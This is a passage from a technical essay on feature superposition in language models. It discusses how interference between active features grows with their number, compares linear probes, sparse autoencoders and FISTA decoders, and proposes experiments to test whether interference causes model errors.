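Language models work well on ordinary text, so a calculation in which most of a layer's outputs are false must leave something out. It assumes a separate threshold unit for each feature, which the model doesn't have, so many of these false activations may never occur. It also assumes that all active features are equally strong. Suppose that 200 features are active in Gemma-2-2B. If all of them have strength 1, typical interference is 0.29 and the expected number of false activations among 32,768 features is about 1,460.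 If 20 have strength 1 and 180 have strength 0.2, typical interference falls to 0.11 and the expected number of false activations to 0.07. The layer then detects the strong features almost perfectly but misses nearly all the weak ones. Both cases have the same number of active latents, so counting them can't distinguish the two.

For this reason, the length of the activation vector may be a better guide than k. A researcher could divide this length by √d to estimate the typical interference, then compare this estimate with the read of a feature the model needs for its answer. The comparison should exclude any large component that is the same on every input, since a bias can cancel it.

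The way the model reads its features also matters. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million features with 100 active at once. They estimate that a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, while a nonlinear decoder needs about 920. Both estimates set unknown constants to 1, and the linear one comes from a guarantee that covers every set of active features. If the readout only has to work for almost every set, the rule for a threshold of 0.5 gives about 11,000 dimensions, and the rule for the best threshold gives about 6,900. In their experiments, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice the width their formula gives with a constant of 1, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions here.

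A width of 4,096 is thus too small for error-free linear reads at this density, but large enough for a good nonlinear decoder. If real models have about 100 active features of comparable strength, their activation vectors probably contain enough information to identify every active feature. It remains unclear whether the model's own layers can extract that information.

### New combinations of familiar features

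An unfamiliar input can contain a new combination of features without containing more features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this case with synthetic activation vectors. In the simplest version of their design, the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. The test data contain the missing pair, and the task is to decide whether feature 1 is above half strength.

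Researchers compared several decoders, including linear probes, sparse autoencoders and FISTA. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect one property from the activation vector. A sparse autoencoder also uses a fixed set of learned linear readouts, followed by a threshold. FISTA is an iterative decoder that starts afresh on each input. Given the true feature directions, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations of features, even with 10,000 features. With directions learned from data, its accuracy was 92% for collections of up to about 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe.

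Sparse autoencoders did no better than the probes, and more training data didn't close the gap. Replacing an autoencoder's fixed reads with FISTA while keeping its learned directions barely helped, because many of those directions were wrong. Learning the directions is hard for other methods too. With 5,000 features, FISTA's own training procedure found directions with a similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

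Decoding with the true directions succeeded, so the activation vectors still contained the answer, and the failures came from the researchers' decoders. These synthetic tests used no language model, and the number of active features was the same for familiar and new combinations. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model makes more errors as k increases.

Interference could make a model fail on new combinations of features, but so could what the next layer learned from the limited set of combinations in training. If feature 1 always appears with feature 2 in training, a layer that needs to detect feature 1 can learn to respond partly to feature 2. It will then make errors when only one of the two is active, and these errors may look like interference. But they come from a learned shortcut, and the layer could make them even if the two features' directions were orthogonal.

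Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their decoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, FISTA with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy, linear probes 95.6% and autoencoders 94.6%. These tasks used ordinary held-out text. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has repeated the main experiment on a real model.

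To separate the two kinds of failure, a researcher has to compare the model's answers with what different decoders recover from the same activation vector. If the model answers correctly but a probe fails, the probe is at fault. If a strong decoder finds the relevant feature but the model answers as though it were absent, the model is failing to use information present in its activations. If the model and every decoder fail, interference may have made the feature unrecoverable, or the earlier layers may never have computed it.

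### More concepts in a prompt, more directions in an activation

The most direct test would be to increase the number of active features in a language model and count its errors. The closest published experiments do this only roughly.

Researchers can push a model towards some trait, such as a formal style, by adding a steering vector to its activations. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 such vectors and combined up to four at a time. With more vectors, the model expressed the intended traits less reliably and its text became less coherent. No way of combining the vectors avoided the problem.

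Random interference between a few features of ordinary strength is unlikely to explain this. In a layer 4,096 wide, four added features of strength 1 cause typical interference of only 0.03. Each would need a strength of 16 for the interference to reach 0.5. Steering vectors may be that strong, but then they also lengthen the activation vector, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it. The traits may also conflict with each other. Even single vectors worked much less well on tasks such as writing emails than on the prompts used to find them, so combining vectors isn't the only source of failure.

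*Sparse but Wrong* points out that when an autoencoder has too few active latents, its latents are mixtures of features, so steering with one activates many features at once. Some of those combinations may never occur in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at the same time. The researcher also doesn't know how many features the intervention added.

An experiment in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* adds concepts through the prompt instead. It adds five or ten plausible wrong answers to ten-option multiple-choice questions while keeping the question the same. With more options, more of the final activation vector's squared length was concentrated in a few entries. Longer contexts had the same effect, though it was weak in the middle layers.

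This measure barely depends on k. With random feature directions, the largest 10% of the entries hold about 44% of the squared length on average, whether one feature is active or a thousand. The greater concentration must therefore have another cause, such as a larger role for directions that lie along a few entries. Extra options also make the question harder, so an increase in errors could have more than one cause.

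Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, report the opposite pattern for random noise, which sharply increased the number of active autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They propose using this count to detect inputs on which a model is unreliable. But an autoencoder counts a feature as active when its read passes a threshold, so interference can raise the count without any new features being present. Unfamiliar activations can also raise the count by themselves, as with the perturbed images.

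Even if k increases on unfamiliar inputs, a model can fail on them for other reasons. It may have dropped a rare feature during training, or it may store the feature but fail to compute it from unusual wording. It may also lack the relevant knowledge, or find the right information and combine it incorrectly. All of these failures could occur in a layer with no overlaps, so a correlation between unfamiliar inputs and errors is not evidence of interference. The same is true for inputs crafted to activate unnatural combinations of features.

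### An experiment that could decide between the views

A decisive experiment would vary the number of active features while keeping the question and its difficulty fixed. For example, a prompt could describe an object by its colour, material, age, owner and place of origin, then ask only about the colour. The experimenter would vary the number of other properties and reorder them to control for position. Because a prompt's concepts are spread over many tokens, each with its own activation vector, the experimenter would also have to confirm that the added properties are present at the token being studied.

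The main measurement is the reads of features known to be absent. The four views lead to different expectations:

| View | Reads of absent features as k increases | Effect of unfamiliar combinations | In later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Spread grows as √k, average near zero | None at the same k and strengths | Noise continues unless something removes it |
| Overlaps can line up | Some reads grow in proportion to k | Depends on the particular set | Errors recur whenever that set appears |
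| Correlations make interference systematic | Reads of related features shift in proportion to k | Helpful contributions become weaker or misleading | Familiar and unfamiliar sets with equal k give different errors |
| Networks remove interference | Can grow in the layer where it arises | Small if correction is general | Little growth until k exceeds the limit of the correction |

Several of these patterns could occur together. A model might have random interference from most features and systematic interference from related ones, and remove some of each kind. The bag-of-words experiments and the tests of error correction in language models give some support to the third and fourth views, but neither measured how interference changes with k in a language model.

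Small changes in k, the number of active features, would be hard to detect. If a token in Gemma-2-2B already has 200 active features, adding four more raises typical random interference by only 1%, and doubling the number to 400 raises it by 41%. A better method is to subtract the reads on a matched prompt without the added concepts. The interference from the original features then largely cancels, and the remaining differences are typically about √(n/d), where n is the number of added features. Going from four to 64 added features should increase this from 0.04 to 0.17 if the contributions are random. If they all add in the same direction, the increase should be sixteenfold instead of fourfold.

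*Sparse but Wrong* plots the reads of all latents on ordinary text and finds a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, narrower at 200 active latents than at 10 or 2,000. But it compares different autoencoders on the same text. The decisive experiment would keep the directions fixed and compare inputs with different numbers of active features.

It should also track individual features over many inputs, because the overall spread mostly reflects the length of the activation vector. When directions are spread evenly, the average squared read across all features is exactly the squared length of the vector divided by d. If the active features have an average overlap of +0.005 with one another, going from 32 to 256 of them increases the overall spread about fourfold, compared with 2.8 times for random signs and eight times for proportional growth. That fourfold increase could come from a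 slight positive bias across all the overlaps or from strong alignment among a few features.

An experimenter can test whether a network removes interference by adding known feature directions to an activation. Simple arithmetic gives the change in every readout at that layer, so the experimenter needs to measure how much of the change remains several layers later, and whether that fraction rises once enough features are active.

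To test whether interference causes the model's errors, an experimenter could add the same set of features in two versions. The first is the ordinary sum of their directions. The second is that sum with its component along the target feature's direction removed, so that it doesn't interfere with reading the target. The two versions have almost the same length and contain almost the same features. Interference with reading the target is responsible if the second version causes far fewer errors, but not if both cause equally many. A network can read a feature along a different direction from the one it uses to store it, so the experimenter would need to remove the component along the reading direction, estimated from how the answer responds to small changes in the activation.

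Repeating the comparison at increasing values of k would show where interference starts to affect the model's behaviour. For the question being tested, the interference-dominated regime would begin at the value of k where the removal prevents as many errors as there are answers the model gets right without it.
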